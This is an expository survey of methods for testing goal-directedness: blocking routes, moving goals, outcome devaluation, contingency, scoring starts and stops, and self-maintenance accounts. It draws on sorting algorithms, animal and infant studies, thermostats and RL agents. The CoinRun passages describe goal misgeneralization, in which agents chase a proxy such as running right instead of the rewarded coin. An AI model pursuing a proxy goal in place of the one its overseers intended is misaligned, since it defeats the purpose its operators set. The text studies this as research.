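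Zhang and colleagues wanted a system with no hidden mechanisms, so they studied sorting algorithms, which put numbers in order. They treated each number as a "cell" that follows its own simple rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its neighbor if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and swaps with the cell there if that cell's value is larger. They then blocked the route by freezing some cells in place. They report that arrays of such cells sorted themselves more reliably than the conventional algorithms did when some cells were frozen, and sometimes became less sorted temporarily while getting around a frozen cell.

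A tester must check that an obstacle blocks the route the system would normally take. For example, the array 3, 2, 1 is to be sorted into ascending order, but the 2 is frozen so that no cell can move it. Under bubble sort, the 3 and the 1 can swap only with the 2, so both are stuck. Under selection sort, the 1 swaps directly with the 3, and the array is in order. Selection sort would have made the same swap if the 2 had not been frozen, so sorting the array required no new means.

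The temporary losses need similar care. Zhang and colleagues call them delayed gratification and score them as

D = (later rise in sortedness − fall in sortedness) ÷ fall in sortedness,

where sortedness is the percentage of cells larger than the cell to their left, counting the first cell as in order. Now take 2, 4, 1, 3 with nothing frozen. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1, then the 2 and the 1, then the 4 and the 3. Sortedness goes from 75 percent to 50, back to 75, and then to 100, so D = (50 − 25) ÷ 25 = 1. The array seems to have made a sacrifice for a later gain. But if one counts the pairs of numbers that are in the wrong order, the array goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and every swap is progress. A positive D can therefore come from the choice of measure. Evidence of a detour would be a higher D with frozen cells than without them, preferably on more than one measure.

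In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the broader program. They repeat Okasha's point that the same behavior can fit many goals, and add that a goal explains nothing unless it is tied to something observable besides the outcome. For example, they ask whether dying was the goal of a stem cell that fails to differentiate and dies. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that the goal-directedness of organisms evolved by natural selection. The science writer Philip Ball replied that the pair had attacked too broad a target, but in *A response to 'Biological agency'* he agrees that it would take strong evidence to show that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency.

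The objection is weak against a prediction made in advance. The earlier model of tadpole faces yielded such a prediction, which turned out to be wrong, so the hypothesis was at least testable.

### Removing an obstacle

A tester can also make the task easier. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. When the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the barrier away and showed them two new films. In one, the small circle made the same jump through empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times, which suggests they had expected the direct path. A second group, which had first watched the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, did not look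 longer at the jump.

This is a test of observers, because the circles had no goals. Infants apparently treated one of them as if it had a goal. Adult testers can make the same mistake, which is a good reason for the scorer not to know which trials are the controls.

The design is still useful for testing the system that acts. Once the barrier is removed, the familiar movement is no longer the most efficient one, so a system that repeats itself will behave differently from one that takes the best available route. Suppose an agent learned to get its report from a backup site in 12 steps while the main site was down. When the main site comes back, the agent could get the report in 4 steps, but if it were acting from habit, it would still take the 12-step route.

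A goal-directed agent might take 12 as well if it does not know that the site is back. If checking costs 2 steps and the agent gives the site a probability *p* of working, it should expect to need

2 + 4*p* + 12(1 − *p*)

steps if it checks first. That is fewer than 12 only if *p* is above 0.25. An agent that thinks the site has a 20 percent chance of working is right to take the detour, so the tester should announce the repair.

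### Moving the goal

If the report is always in the same folder, an agent that gets there by many routes may be heading for the folder rather than the report. The standard example of this problem in AI comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall.

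The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

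Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a simpler baseline, a policy that only moves or jumps to the right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the trained agent got it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. Corrected for chance, that is

(0.5913 − 0.5550) ÷ (1 − 0.5550) = 0.08.

Even this may overstate how strongly the agent pursues the coin. The right-moving policy does nothing to avoid enemies, and Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the trained agent did slightly better because it survived longer.

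After ruling out the coin, a tester still has to find out what the agent is tracking. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was heading for the end wall by making that wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The agent's program also had a component, called the critic, that estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so an inspector who looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the wall was the goal.

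The result fits "move right" better than "reach the wall," but the agent may be moving right out of habit, following a rule to keep going right and avoid danger without trying to reach any particular place. Blocking the route would help test this. In a level where the only way to the right-hand end begins with a long walk left, an agent trying to reach that end should turn back, while one with a habit of moving right should get stuck. The tester would first have to check that the agent can walk left, since training may never have required it.

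Langosco and colleagues studied the difference between goals and rules in a small grid world, using Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares an agent description with a device description. They constructed a path to the place where the goal used to be. The path's surprise was 14.1 nats under the agent description and 30 under the device description, so the method confidently classed it as an agent's. They also constructed the path of a system that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method gave that system only a 7 percent chance of being an agent. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but the researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

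Moving a goal can also show which of its features matter. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line lay on the way. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so either choice was consistent with that training.

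Later work focused on what training would prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues had already found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and found that it could find coins anywhere. A little variety was apparently enough to make the coin a better guide to reward than the direction. This variety also makes the test harder to interpret, because a moved coin is no longer unfamiliar to an agent that has often seen it in different places.

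### Making the outcome worthless

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

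Psychologists use a more controlled version of this test, called outcome devaluation. It relies on the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also draws. In goal-directed behavior, an agent selects actions according to their outcomes, whereas habitual behavior is relatively insensitive to the outcome's value.

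Adams and Dickinson ran the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, which put each group off that kind. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it delivered no pellets. Rats that had gone off the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had gone off the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

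Experimenters must withhold the pellets during the test, because if pressing produced the now disgusting pellets, even a rat that pressed out of habit would soon learn to stop. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.9, and the pellet's value drops from 1 to −1. A rat that works out what pressing leads to will revise the value of a press from 0.9 to −0.9 before it touches the lever, while a rat that has stored only the average result of past presses will still value a press at 0.9.

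More training can remove the effect of devaluation. In 1982, Adams found that devaluing the pellets reduced lever pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but not in rats that had made 500. This suggests that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. A tester who devalued the pellets only after long training might wrongly conclude that the rats had never cared about them.

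The same transition has been difficult to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people through extra training. It also describes an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy participants did. Strong habits could explain this difference, but so could the patients' poorer knowledge of which response earned which outcome. Someone who does not know what an action leads to cannot stop doing it because the result has lost its value.

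Schulz and Scheuber propose a version for AI agents but have not run it. The tester would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one for a long time, rewarding them for responding to cues. The tester would then either set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase or tell the copies that the outcome is worthless, and test both without feedback. If the agent keeps responding, there are two possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

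| | Strong habit | Weak goal-directed control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the agent ignores the devaluation | Only after long training | After short and long training alike |
| What it knows about which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| What happens if the tester silences the pathway from cue to response | It responds to the devaluation again | It still ignores it |

The test in the last row requires an agent in which the tester can find that pathway and separate it from the rest. For a language model, Schulz and Scheuber consider this test the most informative of the three, because the model has read about habits and might reproduce the textbook pattern. To check the other two, they suggest a "told copy" of the model, which is given a description of the training but isn't trained. If the told copy behaves the same way, the tester cannot attribute the result to the training.

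### Breaking the link between action and outcome

An outcome can keep its value while the action stops making any difference to it. Psychologists measure the difference an action makes as

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10 percent of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise, so the contingency is 0.1. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 10 percent of the seconds without a press, which reduces the contingency to 0. Pellets still follow presses as often as before and taste as good. A habit that depends only on how often reward follows the action should persist, but a rat that presses in order to get pellets has no reason to continue. In 1980, Hammond found that rats pressed much less for water when it came just as often without pressing.

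The free food might also reduce pressing by filling the rats up or keeping them busy, so the control group should get free pellets of a different kind at the same rate. Pressing then loses its benefit only for the group whose free pellets match the ones they work for.

Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an action is intentional only if it depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will produce it. Researchers can test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing the contingency between the action and the outcome. By this standard, walking up to food is poor evidence of intention. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Heyes and Dickinson's later view that only strict laboratory tests can establish intentions in animals.

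An experiment Hershberger published in 1986 shows why they were so strict. He put chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved away from them at twice their speed when they approached, and toward them at twice their speed when they retreated. A chick that walked a meter toward the food therefore ended up a meter farther from it. The chicks kept approaching the cup and largely failed to learn to walk away from it. In an ordinary runway, the same behavior would have looked like competent pursuit of food.

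Schulz and Scheuber varied contingency in their own experiment on a small language model. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments, so contingency clearly affected later learning. The experiment does not show whether either copy acted for the sake of the reward, because the researchers did not break the link between actions and rewards after training and check whether the original behavior changed.

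### The order of the tests

The following order keeps earlier tests from spoiling later ones:

1. Check that the system can carry out every response the tests call for, and that it can detect each change.
2. Move the goal. If the system ignores the move, write a new goal hypothesis and test it on fresh trials.
3. Block the usual route, and in separate trials remove an obstacle.
4. Break the link between the action and the outcome.
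5. Make the outcome worthless.

The tester moves the goal early because blocking the route to the wrong goal reveals little. Devaluation comes last because it is hard to undo, and a rat that no longer wants its pellets is of little use in other tests. With software, a tester can avoid most of these problems by using a fresh copy for each test, provided the copies do not share a memory. The tester still has to settle the goal hypothesis first.

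A goal-directed system that lacks ability can seem to act out of habit. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave their language-model agent standard capability tests before changing its surroundings. They also used changes that kept the task equally difficult, as mirroring a maze does, so a harder task cannot explain a drop in performance.

When an agent's ability is limited, the tester can measure it and take it into account. Suppose an agent uses another route in 45 percent of trials when its usual route is blocked. If it manages that route in only 50 percent of trials when told to take it, it is using nearly all its ability, but if it manages 95 percent, it is using less than half.

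Lack of information has the same effect. A rat may not have learned that its pellets are disgusting, so the experimenter should offer it some after the test to see whether it refuses them. An AI agent may have missed the message that nobody needs the report. The tester can ask a separate copy of the agent what the message said, since asking the copy under test would draw its attention to the change. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* notes that language models often fail to ask clarifying questions, so the tester can't rely on the agent to ask.

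Learning during the test causes the opposite mistake and makes a habit look goal-directed. If a system values an action at 0.9 and lowers that value by 10% each time the action goes unrewarded, the value falls to about 0.31 after ten attempts. A tester who looked only at the eleventh attempt would think the system had understood the change. The first response after a change is the most informative, and the tester should turn off further training. A language-model agent can also learn from the record of its recent actions, so the tester should clear it before each trial.

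In their CoinRun study, Armstrong and colleagues also tried their own method. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. Before the final test, it had explored levels with moved coins and formed two guesses about what the reward was. A human chose one, and the agent trained on that guess in the new levels. After this training, it turned back for coins it had passed, so it was tracking the coin by then. But its score shows what it could learn to pursue with that help, while the standard agent's score shows what its original training had taught it. Separately, a good enough imitator might pass even on its first response.

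## Testing when a system starts, stops and makes mistakes

The persistence score counts moves toward a goal, whether or not the system had a reason to start or detected that it had reached the goal. An AI agent can therefore score well even if it starts work nobody needs or keeps rewriting a finished report. Two accounts from 2025 treat starting and stopping as part of goal-directedness, so a tester can count several kinds of mistake.

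### Acting on a marker

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed actions have to meet standards of correctness. An action must occur when the organism needs it and not at other times. It must also begin and end at the right moments, have the right strength and target the right thing. They leave open what mechanism produces the action, so both blood clotting and hunting can qualify.

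The goal of clotting is to prevent life-threatening blood loss. Platelets, the cell fragments that form a clot, detect injury indirectly because they have no receptors for it. An injury exposes the blood to collagen, a protein in the vessel wall. Collagen contains repeats of a short amino acid sequence, glycine-proline-hydroxyproline (GPO), and these repeats activate platelets through a receptor called GPVI.

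Hill and colleagues call GPO, a short sequence in collagen, a marker for injury. A marker is distinct from the object or event it indicates, but is a feature of it or regularly found with it, and the organism can use it to reach its goal. Responding to a marker saves time. GPO is always the same, whereas injuries differ in many ways and each exposes a different portion of the collagen. But a marker can also occur without the object or event it usually indicates. GPO on a fatty deposit in an artery can activate platelets where there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

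Markers can also stop an action. The goal of eating is to nourish the body's tissues, but nutrients commonly take several hours to reach them. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. The stretching of the stomach and small intestine helps end the meal much sooner, as do several hormones.

Less is known about what makes a clot stop growing. In *Mistake-making*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2022) suggested that blood loss might regulate the clot. They proposed changing the rate of blood loss, while controlling for other known influences, to see whether the clot grew differently. They knew of no study that had tried to rule out such feedback, though by 2025 they thought it unlikely.

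### Separating the marker from the condition

To find out what triggers an action, a tester can supply the marker without the condition, and then the condition without the marker. Trials with both present and with neither present serve as controls.

The biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert ran part of such a test on toads. He showed them moving shapes when no prey or predator was present, and they approached rectangles that moved lengthwise, as a worm does. A tester could add real worms, some of them lying still, and record how often the toads approach.

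| | Wormlike movement | No wormlike movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm present | 95% | 10% |
| No worm present | 90% | 5% |

On average, the movement raises the rate of approach by 85 percentage points and the worm raises it by 5. The toads respond almost entirely to the marker, but this does not mean their goal is to catch moving rectangles. A toad that wanted food and could recognize it only by its movement would behave the same way.

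What the animal learns afterward is better evidence of its goal. The roundworm *C. elegans* at first approaches certain harmful bacteria that smell like its food, but learns from experience to avoid the smell. This would be hard to explain if the smell itself had been the goal. A failure to learn is harder to interpret. Hens sit on golf balls as if to hatch them, and Oderberg, Hill and colleagues suspect in *Biological mistakes* (2026) that training them not to would be a waste of time. They call sitting on the ball an unavoidable mistake, because a healthy hen cannot tell a golf ball from an egg.

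For feeding, a tester could inflate a balloon in an animal's stomach to stretch it without food, and drip nutrients into the animal's blood to feed it without stretching the stomach. If stretching were the only marker, the animal would stop eating early in the first case and eat a normal meal in the second. But the hormones might respond to the drip, so the tester would have to control for them too. Clotting presents the same difficulty. Bacteria, viruses and cancers can also activate platelets, so a clot that formed without any GPO might be a response to another marker.

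### From initiation to termination

Some theorists define a goal as whatever state a system tends to settle into. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object that no system could then fail. They propose three requirements instead:

- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behavior from the start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
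- **Modulatory execution.** The system must be able to compensate for disturbances and to use a variety of means.
- **Termination.** After succeeding, the system moves on to something else. After failing, it either continues in a way that takes the failure into account or abandons the goal for another that serves the same wider purpose.

Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a party guest who wants ginger ale and tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a store and finally a café. If the café had none either, the guest could settle for iced tea, which would be coherent abandonment. Opening the same empty refrigerator all evening would be blind repetition, which they do not count as goal-directed.

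Repeating a failed action can be sensible, since a visitor may have to knock several times before anyone answers. A tester can distinguish sensible from blind repetition by changing the evidence that another attempt will work, which should not affect how often a blind repeater tries. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone is home, a person at home hears each knock half the time, and an answer is worth the effort of 15 knocks. Another knock is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/15, or 6.7 percent. The chance is 25 percent for the first knock, 17 for the second, 10 for the third and 5.6 for the fourth, so the visitor should leave after three. If a light in the window raises the chance that someone is home to 90 percent, the visitor should knock up to six times before leaving.

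### Infants who search in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama apply their requirements to the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants aged 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant still searches at A.

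The error is more common after more trials at A and after a longer delay, although it disappears if the delay is very long. A delay of about 3 seconds is enough to produce the error at 8 months, but at 10 months it takes about 5 seconds.

Infants seem to search at A out of habit. In another experiment, researchers moved infants to the other side of the table after the trials at A, which put B in the direction where A had been. The infants then searched correctly at B, apparently because they kept searching in the same direction. Without this result, a tester might conclude that the infant's goal is place A, much as the CoinRun agents ran to the right and ignored the coin.

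Barandiaran and Rama think the infant is pursuing the toy and makes a mistake. They think the habit of moving toward A competes with a short-term memory of the toy at B, and the infant fails to coordinate the two. Infants do not reliably make the error when they only have to look, and they do better at B if they search standing up instead of sitting.

The evidence that the toy is the goal comes mainly from what infants do during and after the search. If someone moves the box at A while an infant is on the way to it, the infant changes course. Infants who find the box empty look more at the people around them, which suggests surprise. Infants typically repeat the error for five to seven trials and then correct it. Some go straight from A to B when they don't find the toy.

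That last behavior would be the strongest evidence, because an infant who only wanted to reach A would have no reason to go on. But Barandiaran and Rama know of it only from conversations with psychologists. They found little published on what happens right after a failed search, and no A-not-B study that put obstacles in the infants' way, so their case combines results from different experiments. A researcher could improve on this by leaving both boxes within reach after the error and recording how often infants go to B. A control group that had not seen anyone hide a toy would show how often infants explore the second box anyway.

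### A scoring sheet

Together, the two accounts suggest a scoring sheet. Before the trials, the tester writes down when the action is needed, what counts as finishing, when the goal is out of reach and how much time the system has to respond.

| Rate | Trials to include | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False starts | The action is not needed | The system acts anyway |
| Missed starts | The action is needed | The system has not acted by the deadline |
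| Late stops | The system has reached the goal | It is still acting after the deadline |
| Justified abandonment | The goal is out of reach, and the system has evidence of this | It stops in time and turns to something that serves the wider purpose |
| Unjustified abandonment | The goal is within reach and worth the effort | It gives up |

A system that acts in 6 of 40 trials where the action is not needed has a false-start rate of 15 percent. Only the rate of justified abandonment should be high. The sheet includes unjustified abandonment because a system that always gave up at once would otherwise get a perfect score for abandoning hopeless goals.

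Some false starts are reasonable. If a missed start does nine times as much harm as a false one, a system should act whenever the probability that action is needed exceeds 10 percent. Avoiding false starts can also slow a response. Immune cells called T cells go through several intermediate steps before they respond to a molecule, which reduces mistaken attacks on the body's own cells but delays the response to an infection. A tester should therefore report false and missed starts separately, along with the deadline.

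### Three heating controllers

The uninsulated house from the discussion of directive correlation loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat per degree and has a 5-kilowatt furnace. Any of three controllers could run the furnace.

- A thermostat switches the furnace fully on when its sensor reads below 19.5 °C and off when it reads above 20.5 °C.
- A set-point regulator adjusts the power continuously to hold the sensor at 20 °C.
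- An open-ended maximizer makes the room as warm as it can, and its fuel is free.

On a night when the outside temperature stays at −5 °C, all three end up running the furnace at its full power of 5 kilowatts, and the room settles at 20 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, the thermostat switches the furnace on and off, the regulator runs it at 2 kilowatts, and the maximizer still runs it at 5, which heats the room to 35 °C.

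The tester hypothesizes that the system's goal is to keep the room at 20 °C. An ice pack on the sensor produces the marker of a cold room, a low temperature reading, when the room is not cold. A lamp beside the sensor hides that marker when the room is cold.

| Rate | Thermostat | Regulator | Maximizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False starts, room already warm | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False starts, ice pack on sensor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
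| Missed starts, lamp beside sensor | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Late stops, mild night | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The thermostat makes the same kinds of mistake as the platelets. Its overall rate of false starts depends on how many ice-pack trials the tester includes, so those trials need a separate row. The maximizer runs continuously, so it never misses a start.

The tester has to define stopping carefully for the regulator, which supplies heat all through a cold night. If the regulator shut down on reaching 20 °C, the room would cool again. When the goal is to keep a state, the tester should count heating beyond that state as a late stop. The thermostat has a stopping condition for each burst of heating, but neither device has one for the job as a whole.

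The maximizer has no stopping condition. If the tester changes the goal hypothesis to "as warm as possible," no temperature completes the goal, so the rate of late stops is undefined and the tester should not report it as zero.

A maximizer that loses points for using fuel can appear to have a target temperature. Suppose it gains 10 points for the first kilowatt of heating and 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the next four, but loses 5 points for each kilowatt it uses. It then uses three kilowatts, which on a 5 °C night keeps the room at 20 °C, just as the regulator would. If the tester reduces the penalty to 3 points per kilowatt, the maximizer uses a fourth kilowatt and the room warms to 25 °C, while the regulator keeps it at 20 °C.

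A definite target also doesn't guarantee that a system will stop. A controller that maximized the estimated probability that the room was at 20 °C could go on taking readings forever, because each might raise that estimate slightly. A penalty for each reading would give it an incentive to stop.

To test abandonment, the tester can disconnect the radiators so that the furnace no longer warms the room. The thermostat and the regulator keep the furnace running all night. A maximizer that pays for fuel shuts it off if it can tell that the heat isn't reaching the room.

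### Who sets the standard

The main objection is that the tester supplies the standard of correctness. The maximizer does badly on the sheet only because the tester wrote down 20 °C. One could even score a ball in a bowl this way. A ball that gets stuck in a dent halfway down has stopped before reaching the bottom, but few people would say it has made a mistake.

The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised a related problem for Nagel's theory in 1984. When an immune system attacks the body's own cells, its goal-directed mechanisms are working, so the theory seems to imply that destroying those cells is the goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, but the immune system cannot tell a marker on the body's cells from a marker for an infection. This explains the error if one already knows the goal.

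More broadly, Oderberg and colleagues answer that the standard comes from the organism's need to survive, stay healthy and reproduce. They accept that standards vary with the environment. An activity level that suits a polar bear in the Arctic may not suit it in a desert. But this doesn't make the standard a matter of opinion. Driving on the left is a mistake in the United States and correct in Britain, and neither is a matter of opinion. They add that there can be a fact about whether something is a mistake even when people can't tell.

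Oderberg (2025), in *What is life?*, imagines an animal that looks for prey in the wrong place, wanders about, and then finds the prey. A complete physical description of the three paths would not show that any of them was a mistake. He concludes that correctness is real but cannot be determined from the physics. If he is right, a tester cannot determine it from a record of movements either, and needs to know independently what is good for the animal.

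Barandiaran and Rama base the standard on how an agent's habits and goals depend on one another, and ultimately on self-maintenance. In *Organizational normativity and teleology*, Corti (2023) criticizes the claim that organizational accounts can provide norms that don't depend on an observer.

Both groups largely concede the objection for machines. Oderberg and colleagues hold that artifacts make mistakes only in relation to the living things that build or use them, and Barandiaran and Rama say that designers or users typically assign an artifact's goals. A thermostat that turns on the heat because an ice pack is next to it is therefore making a mistake by its owner's standard. The scoring sheet can still show how well an AI system meets a stated standard, but a low score may mean that the system is following a different one.

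A system's corrections can help identify the standard it follows. Young male zebra finches practice their fathers' song thousands of times. In recordings from their brains, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, were more active when an attempt was closer to the father's version. With the heating controllers, the tester can warm the room to 23 °C. The regulator then cuts the furnace's power, while the maximizer with free fuel does not. But corrections cannot show whether a standard is good for the system that follows it. For example, a hen settled on a golf ball makes no correction because it doesn't detect a mistake.

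## Testing for self-maintenance

Organizational accounts offer a way to tell whether a standard is good for the system that follows it. On these accounts, an organism ought to do whatever it must to keep existing, because if it fails, it and its standards disappear. A tester who accepts this has to examine how the behavior affects the system that produces it, as well as the behavior itself.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) apply the idea to the parts of an organism. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

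1. The part helps to maintain the organization of the system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces several structures, which contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells, removes waste and steadies the body's temperature. The body grows and repairs the heart, and it also produces other parts, such as the lungs and kidneys. Oxygen fails the second condition, because the body needs it but does not make it. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional. A heart that pumps too weakly fails the first condition, which makes it dysfunctional.

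### Processes, constraints and closure

The first two conditions form a circle, which Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define more exactly. They distinguish processes from constraints. A process changes or consumes something, as when oxygen travels from the lungs to the tissues. A constraint affects a process but comes through it unchanged. More precisely, C is a constraint on the process A → B, on a time scale τ, if

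- the process has a different result under C's influence than without it, and
- the features of C that make this difference stay the same, on that time scale, while the process runs.

Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen. They carry it to the neighborhood of every cell, when it would otherwise only diffuse, and they keep their shape while it flows. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, binds briefly to the molecules it works on and returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. Over longer periods, vessels change and enzymes decay, so something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale.

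Montévil and Mossio argue that the energy the heart gives to the blood comes from chemical fuel that each beat consumes in the muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, including its shape, fibers and electrical wiring, which is practically the same after a beat as before it. This is their reply to the objection that the heart is a counterexample because it seems to give its own energy to the blood.

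Since constraints wear out, something has to replace or repair them. Suppose that

A₁ → B₁ under the constraint C₁, on time scale τ₁, and

A₂ → C₁ under the constraint C₂, on time scale τ₂.

One structure, C₁, depends on another, C₂, if C₂ channels a process that gives C₁ features it needs for its own work and would otherwise lack. For example, the heart's architecture (C₁) turns chemical energy into the motion of blood in about a second. The coronary arteries (C₂) channel oxygen and nutrients into the heart muscle, so that its cells can replace worn proteins over days. The heart therefore depends on the arteries. The arteries also depend on the heart, because their walls are living tissue that needs the blood it pumps.

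A set of constraints has closure if each member depends directly on another member, each has another member that depends on it, and the set cannot be divided into two separate closed sets. Constraint X depends directly on constraint Y if Y acts on the last step in producing some feature of X. A much simplified cell in a dish shows how to find a closed set.

| Constraint | What it depends on | What depends on it |
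| --- | --- | --- |
| Membrane | Enzymes that make its lipids | Ribosomes |
| Ribosomes, which assemble proteins | Membrane, which keeps their ingredients concentrated | Enzymes and pigment |
| Enzymes that make lipids | Ribosomes | Membrane |
| Pigment that filters light | Ribosomes | Nothing |
| Glass dish | Nothing in the cell | Membrane, whose raw materials the dish holds |

The membrane, ribosomes and enzymes form a closed set. The set excludes the pigment, because nothing depends on it, and the dish, because it doesn't rely on anything in the cell. The cell still needs the dish, as every organism needs some outside conditions, so closure is compatible with a constant exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings.

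Researchers cannot observe closure at a single moment, because the constraints act over different timescales. Montévil and Mossio think a description of an adult mammal has to cover timescales from fractions of a second to a substantial part of the animal's life. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete map of an organism's constraints, and they recommend attributing closure to the largest closed set that researchers have mapped.

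### Having a purpose and serving one

The self-maintenance account easily excludes the ball in a bowl, which was a problem for the cybernetic accounts, because the ball's rolling does nothing to make or repair the bowl that constrains it.

A thermostat fails for a similar reason. Mossio and Bich think that cybernetics is too general to explain what is special about organisms. It defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable, regardless of where the range comes from. This definition does not distinguish a room kept at 20 °C from a human body kept at 37 °C, although an owner chose the room's temperature and the body must stay near 37 °C to survive. Feedback also presupposes a system to stabilize. It can explain how a body's temperature stays steady, but not how the body produces the parts that keep it steady.

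The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A thermostat serves its owner's purpose, which is extrinsic to it, because the thermostat's existence does not consist in keeping the room warm. Sweating serves an intrinsic purpose because it helps maintain the organism that grows the sweat glands. As a visible sign of the difference, Mossio and Bich point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart. By contrast, most of an animal's organs decay quickly outside the animal.

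### Flames, beneficiaries and self-sacrifice

A candle flame seems to maintain itself too. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes the wax that fuels it, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen. Physicists call flames, whirlpools and hurricanes dissipative structures, meaning patterns that last only as long as energy and matter flow through them.

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues accepted that flames maintain themselves and so have a goal in a minimal sense. They denied that a flame's parts have functions, because all the parts make the same contribution. Mossio and Bich later left open whether flames have an intrinsic goal. Some theorists hold that the overall pattern of a flame or whirlpool constrains the molecules in it and thereby helps to preserve itself. Others think the pattern is only an effect of outside conditions. Mossio and Bich concede that flames have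 an intrinsic goal if the first group is right. They more firmly deny that the water cycle has one. Rain feeds rivers and the sea returns water to the clouds, but the slope of the land constrains the rivers, and the cycle would continue even if rivers never altered their beds.

The concession about flames is awkward because anyone who rejected the cybernetic accounts for counting the ball as goal-directed will probably object to a theory that counts a candle flame too.

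García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a different problem: the account does not identify who benefits. He describes three molecules, A, B and C, where A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. Each constrains the production of the next, so the three seem to meet the definition of closure, but they only produce more molecules, and no individual benefits. The reaction also uses up its raw materials quickly, which undermines the conditions it needs. García-Valdecasas adds that something can be necessary for an effect without existing to produce it, as hearts are necessary for heart attacks.

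The last point is easy to answer, since heart attacks do not help to maintain the organism. The case of the three molecules is harder to answer. Mossio and colleagues deny a function to a catalyst that only produces copies of itself, unless the system also makes something that contributes differently, such as a membrane. They could deny functions to A, B and C on the same grounds, by saying that all three contribute in the same way. They could also say that the beneficiary is whatever system would cease to exist if the activity stopped.

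García-Valdecasas wants a further constraint that holds the network together, and finds it in a model by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon's "autogen" is a hypothetical particle, resembling a virus, in which a set of catalysts also produces molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops the reaction before it exhausts the raw materials. If the shell breaks where there are fresh materials, the reaction starts again and builds a new one, whereas a candle that has gone out does not relight itself. A tester could therefore break the particle open and check whether it closes up again with a working set of catalysts inside.

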